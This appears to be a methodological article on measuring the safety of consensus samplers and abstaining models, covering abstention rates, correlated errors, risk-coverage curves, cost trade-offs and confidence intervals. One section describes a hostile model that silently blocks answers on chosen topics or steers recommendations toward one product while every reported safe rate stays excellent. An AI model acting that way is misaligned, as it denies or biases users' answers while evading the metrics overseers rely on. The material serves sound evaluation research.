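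An attacker is worse than a persistent user because an attacker also retries after a safe answer, so the chance of eventually getting an unsafe answer can exceed the conditional unsafe rate. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, illustrates this with hypothetical attacks that succeed 1%, 3% or 5% of the time. At 1% per attempt, the probability that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 39%. Real attempts may be near copies of one another, so the probability can rise more slowly with repeated attempts. The survey recommends publishing the whole sequence of cumulative results. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over many steps, found that additional runs of every model tested exposed failures that earlier runs had missed.

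Few studies take enough samples per prompt to detect this. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a prompt's failure rate settle only after about 20 to 50 samples. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will show no failures in 86% of three-sample tests and 8% of 50-sample tests. Taking few samples per prompt doesn't bias the average failure rate over many prompts, but it gives far too low a count of the prompts that can ever produce a failure.

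### Pooling easy and hard prompts

R has no effect on the conditional unsafe rate of consensus sampling for a single prompt, but it can have a large effect over a mixture of prompts. Suppose half of all prompts are easy, with Z = 0.9 and 0.1% of deliveries unsafe, and the other half are hard, with Z = 0.1 and 5% of deliveries unsafe.

| R | Abstention rate | Unsafe-delivery rate | Hard prompts' share of deliveries | Pooled conditional unsafe rate |
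|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.30% | 10% | 0.59% |
| 2 | 41% | 0.52% | 16% | 0.89% |
| 5 | 30% | 1.07% | 29% | 1.52% |
| 10 | 17% | 1.68% | 39% | 2.03% |
| No limit | 0% | 2.55% | 50% | 2.55% |

The pooled conditional unsafe rate more than triples between R = 1 and R = 10, although the rate for each kind of prompt does not rise. At R = 1 the sampler leaves most hard prompts unanswered, so they contribute little to the pooled rate. With more rounds it answers more of them, and their 5% unsafe rate raises the pooled rate. A reader who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that extra rounds make the sampler accept worse outputs.

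The effect can also reverse. If the hard prompts were the safer ones, with the 5% and the 0.1% swapped, the pooled rate would fall from 4.5% at R = 1 to 3.1% at R = 10, and extra rounds would seem to make the sampler safer. This is quite possible in practice, since the many ways to word a harmless essay may be enough to leave two models with little overlap on a prompt.

The same problem arises when classifiers that abstain are compared across groups of people or images. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) studied models that handle images and text, using one confidence threshold for all groups. It points out that the worst group's error rate can be low because the model abstained on most of that group. It therefore also reports a *coverage gap*, the overall coverage minus that of the least-covered group, and gives no error rate for a group with fewer than 25 answered images. In the table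 above, the gap is 40 percentage points at R = 1 and 17 at R = 10.

An overall abstention rate can also hide unfairness between groups. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a model's uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups, so abstaining when uncertain can widen the differences in accuracy between groups. An overall abstention rate of 50% could mean that one group gets answers to nearly everything and another gets almost none.

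### A model that silences the others

An adversarial model can do damage by blocking outputs, without getting anything unsafe past the sampler. Kalai and colleagues note that at s = 1, a single model can block every output even though the bound on risk still holds.

A hostile model that did this on every prompt would be easy to notice. Suppose instead that it imitates the other models on 99% of prompts and blocks the remaining 1%, say all questions about one company. If the models otherwise agree perfectly, the overall abstention rate rises from 0% to 1%. The conditional safe rate doesn't change because it excludes abstentions, and the non-unsafe rate can only improve. Both rates look excellent even though nobody can get an answer about that company.

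With three models and s = 2, the same attack is much weaker. If the two safe models agree, the sampler abstains on the blocked prompts in half of its runs at R = 1 and in one run in a thousand at R = 10. A small R leaves the sampler more exposed to this attack, even though it gives the tighter bound on risk.

The hostile model can also suppress some answers and let others through. Suppose the two safe models each recommend product A half the time and product B half the time, while the hostile model always recommends B. The formulas for consensus sampling give a 25% chance that a round returns A and a 50% chance that it returns B, so two thirds of the recommendations users receive are for B. No safe rate would reveal this bias, because the safe models would readily have given every delivered answer themselves.

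Published examples of models abstaining selectively come from classifiers. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) proves that an institution can lower its model's confidence on chosen cases without losing accuracy on the rest, and demonstrates this with an attack called Mirage. A lender could use it to turn away certain applicants while appearing cautious. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) calls the practice strategic abstention.

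### When all the models are wrong together

Abstention falls when models agree, whether or not they are right. Suppose three models each give a good answer 70% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, with s = 2 and R = 1. If each has its own bad answer, the sampler abstains on 30% of runs and never returns a bad answer. If all three share a bad answer, it never abstains and returns the bad answer 30% of the time. Abstention rate alone would favor the second group, even though the individual models are equally good in both.

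How often models share errors is an empirical matter, and several studies have measured it, though for wrong answers and not for harmful ones.

#### Unanimous medical answers

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) studies a medical question-answering system that draws eight answers from one model, each with a written rationale. If the answers differ, the system retrieves medical documents and asks again, stopping when all eight agree or after eight rounds. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

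| Question set | Unanimous in the first round | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of 746 unanimous answers were wrong. MedXpertQA is so hard that the system does little better than guessing, yet its eight answers agree at once on more than a quarter of the questions.

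On MedQA, the error rate rises from 13.4% for questions settled in the first round to 58.2% for those settled in the fourth, so a system that abstained when agreement was slow would avoid many errors. But vote counts cannot distinguish the 100 wrong answers among the 746 settled in the first round, because all 746 have eight votes.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the eight rationales supported one another, then showed the model documents that argued against its answer and asked again. Across three of the question sets, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its correct ones. Using both checks to decide when to abstain, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions with an error rate of 9.0%.

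If those averages applied to all 746 questions, the system would withhold about 333 answers, of which 63 would be wrong. Withholding the same number at random would catch about 45 wrong answers, so the method does better than chance, but it withholds roughly four correct answers for each wrong one. The researchers also had to set thresholds separately for each question set. When they pooled MedQA with the medical part of MMLU-Pro, no threshold met the target at any level they tried, because the two sets have different error rates.

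#### Do separate models make separate mistakes?

Eight samples from one model will share that model's misconceptions. Separate models share fewer, though how many fewer depends heavily on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave the same problems to four models from different developers and counted how often all four chose the same wrong answer. They did so on 0.4% of the problems in MATH-500, 3.0% in GPQA (graduate-level science) and 14.3% in MMLU-Pro, where each question has up to ten options.

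Liu also derives a formula for this rate. Suppose four models are each right 70% of the time and, when wrong, pick the most tempting wrong answer 80% of the time. All four would pick that answer 0.3% of the time if their errors were independent, and 5% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.5.

Errors can overlap even more in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are wrong. If that carries over to unsafe outputs, consensus sampling with more accurate models would abstain less, but its remaining errors would be harder to catch.

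#### Unanimous verdicts about rules

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models from three developers to sort conditions taken from rules into those a fixed procedure can check, such as "logs are kept for 24 months", and those that need judgment, such as "the disclosure is adequate". Rhodes collected about 22,000 labels on 832 conditions, then looked at the conditions that all four models called checkable. The rest would go to a judge, which counts as an abstention here. The counts for regulatory text are calculated from the published percentages.

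| | Regulatory text | Rules for a credit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 231 | 73 |
| Actually checkable | 66% | 67% |
| Unanimously called checkable | 33 (14%) | 41 (56%) |
| Wrong among these | 1 | 7 |
| Precision | 97% | 83% |

The models were unanimous four times as often on the agent's rules as on regulatory text, but their unanimous answers were less reliable. Their biases differ on regulatory text, so all four rarely make the same mistake. On the agent's rules, they all tend to call a condition checkable. Rhodes suggests that field names such as "customer_consent_logged" make a matter of judgment look mechanical.

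The difference between one error in 33 and seven in 41 could be due to chance, since both samples are small. The labels treated as correct for the regulatory text also came from a language model, though precision was 99% on a separate synthetic set with known labels.

When Rhodes gave the models more detailed instructions with worked examples, they became unanimous on 71 regulatory conditions that they had disagreed about. This new consensus was right 58% of the time, compared with 89% for consensus that had formed without the extra instructions. The 71 conditions were harder to begin with, and the instructions did help a little, since a majority vote under the old instructions had been right on only 49% of them. But agreement produced by prompting appears to be weaker evidence than agreement that was already there. Making models overlap more by steering them toward one distribution, as proposed,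 would reduce abstention, but it might weaken their agreement as evidence in much the same way.

These studies concern correctness, and most use questions with a short list of options, where models can coincide on a wrong answer far more easily than on a long text. Their results are little evidence about hidden card numbers, which two honest models would almost never produce by accident. The results are more worrying for harms that models could learn from shared training data, such as a common but insecure coding pattern.

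### A safe rate without its definition

A rate can also lose its meaning outside the paper that defined it. Wizwand's leaderboard *Generative AI Output Safety on HarmBench and AdvBench (test)* consists entirely of the simulation results from *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*. Reliable consensus sampling leads with a safe rate of 82.88. Unlike many papers, the page lists the abstention rate beside the safe rate, but it doesn't define "safe rate".

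The figure 82.88 is the source-based rate described earlier, the percentage of runs whose output came from a simulated model labelled safe, whatever that output contained. Given the title, most readers would mistake it for the percentage of harmful requests from the two benchmarks that got a harmless response.

A safe rate reported alone can mislead readers about how samplers compare. Consensus sampling's safe rate of 20.39% looks like a harmful response to four requests out of five, but it abstained on 71.79% of its runs. Readers could conclude that reliable consensus sampling is four times as safe as the original. They could also conclude that an ordinary chatbot is safer than reliable consensus sampling, whose winning score looks poor beside the 100% that all 15 models tested by Fu and colleagues reached on openly stated AdvBench requests. The reported figures support neither conclusion.

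## How can two samplers be compared fairly on both rates?

In the simulations behind that leaderboard, consensus sampling answered about a quarter of the requests and reliable consensus sampling answered all of them. When two samplers differ this much in how often they answer, neither rate alone is enough to rank them. The same problem arose much earlier in *selective prediction*, the study of classifiers that may decline a case, and most of the methods developed there also work for samplers.

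### Risk–coverage curves

A selective classifier gives each answer a confidence score and withholds the answer if the score is below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers the *selective risk*, which is the error rate among the remaining answers. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk at every level of coverage.

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, varied the confidence threshold for Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. At the low end, the model answered 98.7% of the questions and got 23.6% of those answers wrong. A higher threshold cut coverage to 63.7% and the error rate to 9.4%. By these figures, the higher threshold withheld about 105 more answers, 52 of them wrong. Withholding 105 at random would have caught about 25 wrong ones, so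 the confidence score helped identify errors, although about half of the withheld answers were right.

Ortiz then gave the model 6 frames from each video instead of up to 18. The same threshold still produced an error rate of about 9%, but coverage fell to 53.7%, so a paper that reported only the error rate would have missed the change. Because median confidence stayed at 0.9, Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence doesn't reflect when it lacks evidence. That may be true, but in this test the threshold kept the error rate steady by reducing coverage.

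For users who want as many answers as possible within a fixed error rate, the useful comparison is coverage, the share of questions answered, at that rate. Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, trained a separate program to predict which of a model's answers about images would be right. With at most 1% of answers wrong, their best system answered 32.9% of the questions, compared with 15.8% for the best earlier one. When a tenth of the questions came from a harder, adversarial set, the model answered fewer than 5% using its own probabilities as confidence scores, and 25.4% using the trained program.

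For consensus sampling, the number of rounds R acts as the threshold. Its curve for a single prompt is flat because R doesn't affect the conditional unsafe rate. In the earlier three-output example, the curve stays at 2.47% at every level of coverage.

### The area under the curve

Researchers often rank classifiers by the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Lower is better. Traub and colleagues criticise this measure in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* because selective risk covers only the answers that the system has accepted, whereas a general ranking should reflect the risk for any case that comes in. They propose the *generalised risk*, the share of all cases that end in an accepted error, and call the area under its curve AUGRC. For samplers, selective risk corresponds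 to the conditional unsafe rate and generalised risk to the unsafe-delivery rate.

The two areas can lead to different conclusions about which sampler is better. Suppose samplers C and D each produce five outputs, two of them unsafe, and deliver them in order of confidence, highest first. C's unsafe outputs come first and last, while D's come second and third.

| Coverage | C, conditional unsafe rate | C, unsafe-delivery rate | D, conditional unsafe rate | D, unsafe-delivery rate |
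|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 33.3% | 20% | 66.7% | 40% |
| 80% | 25% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 49.7% (AURC) | 24% (AUGRC) | 41.3% (AURC) | 28% (AUGRC) |

D is better on AURC, but C is better on AUGRC. Each sampler has six pairs of one safe and one unsafe output. C ranks the safe output higher in three of them and D in only two, so C separates safe from unsafe outputs slightly better. D still has the better AURC because C's most confident output is unsafe, and that output counts heavily at low coverage.

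Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derive the exact weight of each error in AURC in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*. The weight is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases whose confidence is no higher than the error's. Weights average 1 over all cases. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.7, one at the top 1% mark has 4.6, and one at the top 0.1% mark has 6.9. In AUGRC, the weight is proportional to G, so no error can count for more than twice the average.

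Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of them. On one dataset, a method that was both less accurate and worse at ranking its errors got a better AURC than another method, because the other method made a few very confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images. A judge model could cause the same problem for samplers, since a false alarm on a sampler's most confident output would raise its AURC far more than one on a low-confidence output.

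AUGRC is the better general measure, but the curve is more useful to someone who already knows what coverage they need. At 20% coverage, D returns only safe outputs and C only unsafe ones, so D is the better choice there despite its worse AUGRC. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the area to the relevant range when parts of the curve don't matter. AUGRC also can't be computed for samplers that have no setting to vary, because they provide only one point instead of a curve.

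### Matched coverage

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two models, each measured at a single coverage, which is the share of questions a model answers. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. The other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gets fewer questions wrong (0.05% of all questions, against 8%), but the second gets more right (72%, against 4.95%). These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% right if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. A fair test therefore has to compare the models' errors at the same coverage.

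They used matched coverage to compare two ways of making a language model abstain. *Abstention training* teaches the model itself when to decline. *Selective answering* leaves the model unchanged and withholds its answers when a separate confidence score is too low. A method can end up with fewer errors at the same coverage in only two ways, by giving better answers or by choosing better which answers to withhold. The paper separates the two by starting from the untrained model's errors:

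remaining errors = original errors − net corrections − wrong answers withheld

Net corrections are the wrong answers that became right minus the right ones that became wrong. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and two methods each withhold 30 answers, 24 of which were originally wrong. The first method changes no answers, so 16 errors remain among its 70 answers, or 22.9%. The second corrects six wrong answers and spoils two right ones, which leaves 12 errors, or 17.1%. The methods are equally good at withholding, so the second has a lower error rate only because of its four net corrections.

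Zhang and colleagues found something similar for TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and gives abstentions a score of zero. Across three models and three sets of factual questions, an average of 84.3% of the questions on which TruthRL abstained were ones the original model had got wrong. For selective answering, the figure was 59.5% with a simple confidence score based on the model's own probabilities, and 84.6% with *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers. TruthRL still made fewer errors than selective answering, but its remaining advantage came from better answers.

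They therefore tried training a model only for accuracy and adding a confidence filter afterwards. At matched coverage, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than those of two other abstention training methods. The advantage over TruthRL is uncertain, because the new approach did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons, and 27 coin tosses would produce at least 17 heads about one time in eight. Users can also change the new approach's coverage by moving the filter's threshold, whereas TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

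#### The two consensus samplers at matched coverage

Discarding some outputs at random can lower the coverage of a sampler that has no confidence score. This is a crude way to abstain, so a sampler that does worse than one thinned at random is choosing badly which outputs to withhold or producing poor outputs. The table applies this method to the simulation results in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*, counting abstentions in the denominator as before.

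| Setting | Coverage | Consensus sampling, safe | Consensus sampling, unsafe | Reliable consensus sampling after random discards, safe | Reliable consensus sampling after random discards, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | 28.2% | 20.4% | 7.8% | 23.4% | 4.8% |
| Half unsafe | 27.5% | 15.8% | 11.7% | 22.4% | 5.1% |
| Collusion | 17.1% | 1.5% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

At the same coverage, reliable consensus sampling returns more safe outputs and fewer unsafe ones in all three settings. This is much stronger evidence for it than the published comparison of safe rates.

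This result holds only for these simulated models and for labels that depend on which model produced an output. It reverses in the three-output example, where the hostile model always returns the same unsafe output. At R = 3, consensus sampling has 78.9% coverage and returns an unsafe output in 1.95% of runs. Reliable consensus sampling, reduced to the same coverage, would return one in 11.2% of runs.

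### Counting individual changes

Totals can hide how two methods differ on individual prompts. In *Lost in Contrast*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this by running two decoding rules on the same questions and counting every change of outcome. Both rules compare a model's predictions from a photo with its predictions from a distorted copy, then favour the tokens that the original photo supports more strongly. This can correct answers that the model would otherwise have guessed with little use of the photo.

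When the prompt tells the model to reply "UNKNOWN" if it can't answer, the older rule has the side effect of making the model less likely to abstain. This is because the rule subtracts the prediction for a distorted photo, and distortion often makes "UNKNOWN" more likely. The new rule compares the predictions for the real and distorted photos without the abstention instruction, and applies it only to the real photo.

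The test used 2,424 photos of food. For the model LLaVA-Mistral, abstaining was the right choice on 949 of them, because the model didn't rank the correct dish first and failed to name it in ten separate attempts. These are the outcomes on those 949 photos.

| Older rule | New rule: correct | New rule: wrong | New rule: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 9 | 0 |
| Wrong | 6 | 831 | 37 |
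| Abstained | 0 | 4 | 29 |

Abstentions doubled from 33 to 66, with 37 gained and 4 lost. All 37 new abstentions replaced wrong answers. If gaining and losing an abstention were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in ten million experiments. Another 15 photos switched between correct and wrong answers, which can't be seen from the totals alone.

Over all 2,424 photos, both rules gave 852 correct answers. The new rule gave 50 fewer wrong answers and abstained 50 more times, although 17 of the extra abstentions were on photos that were not labeled as requiring one.

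A similar table of safe, unsafe and empty results would work well for samplers, but some of the changes it recorded would be due to chance. These two rules always choose the highest-scoring token, so each gives the same output every time. A random sampler can return different outcomes for the same prompt, so some results will change even between two runs of the same sampler. Running each sampler twice would show how many results change this way.

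Running consensus sampling and reliable consensus sampling on the same random draws can remove part of this noise from the comparison, because the two differ only when all R rounds fail.

### When one sampler dominates another

One sampler *Pareto dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. We can then prefer it without deciding which measure matters more. For samplers, the most useful pair of measures is the safe-delivery rate, which should be high, and the unsafe-delivery rate, which should be low. On the food photos, the new decoding rule dominates the older one because it gives the same number of correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

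Comparing samplers on abstention rate instead of safe-delivery rate can change the result. Suppose one sampler returns 60% safe and 40% unsafe outputs, and another returns 65% safe and 5% unsafe outputs and abstains the other 30% of the time. The second is better on both safe and unsafe deliveries. But it doesn't dominate on unsafe deliveries and abstentions, because the first never abstains.

Neither of the samplers from the first section, A and B, dominates the other. A returns 30% safe and 2% unsafe outputs, and B returns 90% and 10%. At A's coverage of 32%, A is slightly better, as the first section showed. But A, as it stands, can't answer more than 32% of requests, so it doesn't suit anyone who needs answers to most of them.

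In the simulations, consensus sampling has a lower unsafe-delivery rate than reliable consensus sampling but also lower coverage, so neither published result dominates the other. However, reliable consensus sampling with random discards can match the coverage of consensus sampling at a lower unsafe-delivery rate. By these measurements, there is no reason to use consensus sampling in any of the three settings.

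### Putting a price on unsafe outputs

If neither sampler dominates, the choice depends on how bad an unsafe output is compared with how good a safe one is. Suppose each safe output brings a benefit b, each unsafe output does harm c, and an abstention counts as zero. (This c is a cost and has nothing to do with coverage.) The average score per run is

score = b × safe-delivery rate − c × unsafe-delivery rate

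Delivering an output is worthwhile only if the conditional safe rate exceeds c / (b + c), where b is the benefit of a safe output and c is the harm of an unsafe one. If c is nine times b, more than 90% of delivered outputs must be safe.

The safe-delivery rate is the special case c = 0, where unsafe outputs carry no penalty. The non-unsafe rate is the case b = 0, where safe outputs earn no credit. Ranking samplers by either rate implicitly adopts a valuation that few people would accept if it were stated openly. Moon's scoring rule, described earlier, also fits this form, with c/b = t / (1 − t) for its threshold t. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one.

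Two samplers have the same score when c/b equals the difference in their safe-delivery rates divided by the difference in their unsafe-delivery rates. For A and B, this is 60/8 = 7.5. B is better when c/b is below 7.5, and A is better when it is above. Once c/b exceeds 15, A's score is negative, so A is worse than a sampler that always abstains, which scores zero.

The same calculation for the results of Cui and colleagues gives these ratios.

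| Setting | Reliable consensus sampling beats consensus sampling if c/b is below | Reliable consensus sampling beats always abstaining if c/b is below | Consensus sampling beats always abstaining if c/b is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | 6.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Half unsafe | 9.6 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Collusion | 4.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

However bad unsafe outputs are, using consensus sampling is never better than both using its rival and returning nothing. In the first column, consensus sampling does score higher than its rival when unsafe outputs are bad enough. With an unsafe minority, for example, this happens when an unsafe output is more than 6.7 times as bad as a safe one is good. But both samplers already have negative scores at that point, so returning nothing would be better than using either.

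The published safe rates could also be read as leaving abstentions out of the denominator. On that reading, reliable consensus sampling would return more safe and fewer unsafe outputs in the first two settings, so it would be better at every ratio. Under collusion, the break-even ratio would rise slightly, from 4.0 to 4.4.

#### Who chooses the ratio?

Users, providers and third parties may disagree about c. A program with a security hole harms both the user who requested it and the people whose data it later exposes. A provider may care most about its reputation, and persistent abstention hurts the user more than the provider. A benchmark therefore cannot set a value of c that is neutral for everyone.

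Dancette and colleagues handle this by reporting *effective reliability*, a score two of them had proposed with other colleagues in 2022, at three different penalties for a completely wrong answer. Such an answer scores minus the penalty, any other answer scores its accuracy, and an abstention scores zero. They set each threshold on validation data before testing it.

Their results show that the ranking can depend on the penalty for an error. Training one large model on more data raised its score from 66.68 to 66.96 when the penalty was 1, but lowered it from 8.21 to 6.29 when the penalty was 100. Both versions used the model's highest answer probability as the confidence score. A reader who saw only the scores for a penalty of 1 would choose the version that does worse when the penalty is high.

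The comparison is clearer when one method scores higher at every penalty tried. In *Lost in Contrast*, two versions of the new rule had higher effective reliability than the basic visual contrast rule at penalties of 1, 10 and 100, for all nine models, on questions that blind people had asked about their photos.

The paper's main score is harder to interpret. It gives one point for each correct answer and one for each abstention that the labels support. For InternVL3.5 on the food photos, the two versions scored 29.1% and 29.4%, while always abstaining would have scored 44.4%, as the researchers point out. Any score for samplers should be compared with the same two trivial baselines, always abstaining and never abstaining.

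#### Where the score breaks down

An abstention isn't always harmless. A person who asks about the symptoms of a stroke may lose valuable time if the sampler returns nothing. If each abstention costs d, the score becomes

score = b × safe-delivery rate − c × unsafe-delivery rate − d × abstention rate

The break-even condition stays the same except that (c − d) / (b + d) replaces c/b. If an abstention is as bad as a safe answer is good (d = b), reliable consensus sampling beats consensus sampling in the unsafe-minority setting as long as an unsafe output is less than 14.4 times as bad as a safe one is good, up from 6.7 times when d = 0. It beats always abstaining as long as that ratio is below 10.7, up from 4.8.

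Samplers are harder to compare when the harms are catastrophic. Suppose one unsafe output does a million times as much harm as a safe output does good. A sampler that returns nothing unsafe in 1,000 test runs could still have a true unsafe-delivery rate of 0.37%. At that rate, the expected harm would be about 3,700 times the largest possible benefit. The test results are therefore consistent with any score from slightly positive to disastrous.

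For such harms, it makes more sense to set a maximum acceptable risk first and then choose the sampler with the highest safe-delivery rate among those that meet it. If the maximum is too low to verify by testing, a proof is needed instead. R-robustness was designed for this purpose, although it limits risk only relative to the safest models.

A single value of c also treats every unsafe output as equally bad. A separate value of c for each type of harm solves part of this problem, but it doesn't help if the harms are connected, as when the same planted security hole reaches thousands of users at once. The total damage may then be much more than thousands of times the damage to one user.

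### How certain are the rates?

In a small experiment, the measured rate can differ substantially from the true rate by chance. An exact 95% interval contains every true rate that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. In the image test by Kalai and colleagues, consensus sampling at R = 1 returned 19 images for 30 prompts, none of them unsafe. The interval for the conditional unsafe rate runs from zero to 17.6%, because at a true rate of 17.6% there would still be a 2.5% chance that all 19 images were safe.

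| Rate | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 11 of 30 | 20% to 56% |
| Unsafe-delivery rate | 0 of 30 | 0% to 11.6% |
| Conditional unsafe rate | 0 of 19 | 0% to 17.6% |

The last interval, for the conditional unsafe rate, is the widest relative to the precision needed, because only delivered outputs count toward that rate. A sampler that abstains often therefore needs more runs for the same precision. Showing that a conditional unsafe rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,700 delivered outputs, all of them safe. At sampler A's coverage of 32%, that would require about 11,500 runs.

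These intervals assume perfect labels. If a judge model labels the outputs, its errors add further uncertainty, which more runs will not remove.

#### Same prompts, several draws

Both samplers should receive the same prompts, so that a difference in their rates can't come from one getting easier prompts. The analysis should keep the two results for each prompt paired. *Lost in Contrast* does this with a *bootstrap*. The researchers drew 512 questions at random from their 512 test questions, allowing repeats, and calculated the average difference between the two methods. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the range of the middle 95% of those averages. One model's score rose by 10.9 points, with an interval of 6.4 to 15.5 points.

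Random samplers also need several draws per prompt, but those draws aren't independent pieces of evidence about the whole set of prompts. Suppose an experiment runs 100 prompts ten times each, and the results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. For estimating an average rate over similar prompts, the 1,000 runs are worth only about as much as 182 independent ones:

1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 182

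An interval that treats all 1,000 runs as independent would be less than half as wide as it should be. Bootstrapping whole prompts, each with all its runs, avoids this error. If the budget is limited, adding prompts usually makes the estimate of an overall rate more precise than adding runs per prompt does.

#### Equal computing budgets

A sampler may perform better only because it uses more computing time. The new rule in *Lost in Contrast* took 1.41 times as long as the older one on average, and another abstention method took 2.29 times as long. Consensus sampling uses every model in each round, so comparing it with a single draw from one model favors it. A fairer baseline would use the same computing time, for example by drawing several outputs and checking them with a judge model.

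The number of rounds allowed, R, is a poor measure of computing time because the sampler stops once it accepts an output. In the three-output example, raising R from 3 to 10 increases the average number of rounds only from 1.9 to 2.5. This change takes about a quarter more computing time and cuts abstention from 21% to 0.6%. Comparing samplers at equal R could therefore be less fair than comparing them at equal average computing time.

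#### Choosing settings on separate data

Trying many settings and reporting the best one makes a sampler look better than it is. Suppose ten settings all have a true unsafe rate of 5%, and an experimenter tests each on 100 separate runs. In about 72% of such experiments, at least one setting will show a rate of 2% or less. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing the setting on one set of prompts and measuring its rates on another.

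The exact wording of a prompt counts as a setting too. *Lost in Contrast* compared four ways of telling a model to abstain, and the choice alone changed one model's score by up to 9.3 points. The researchers used 404 photos that weren't in the final test to choose the wording for their main results.

### What to report

A paper that compares two samplers could include the following without much extra work:

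- the number of safe, unsafe and empty results for each sampler, given separately for harmful, risky-sounding but harmless, and ordinary prompts
- the rules for labelling outputs, including refusals and unreadable replies, and the judge's error rates
- the same counts for every setting tried, such as each value of R and s, with the average computing time
- a table of how outcomes changed between the two samplers on the same prompts
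- the number of draws per prompt, and the results after one, several and many retries
- 95% intervals for the rates and for the differences between samplers, with runs grouped by prompt
- the scores of a sampler that always abstains and one that never does, over a range of values of c/b
- which prompts the researchers used to choose the settings, and which they kept for the final test
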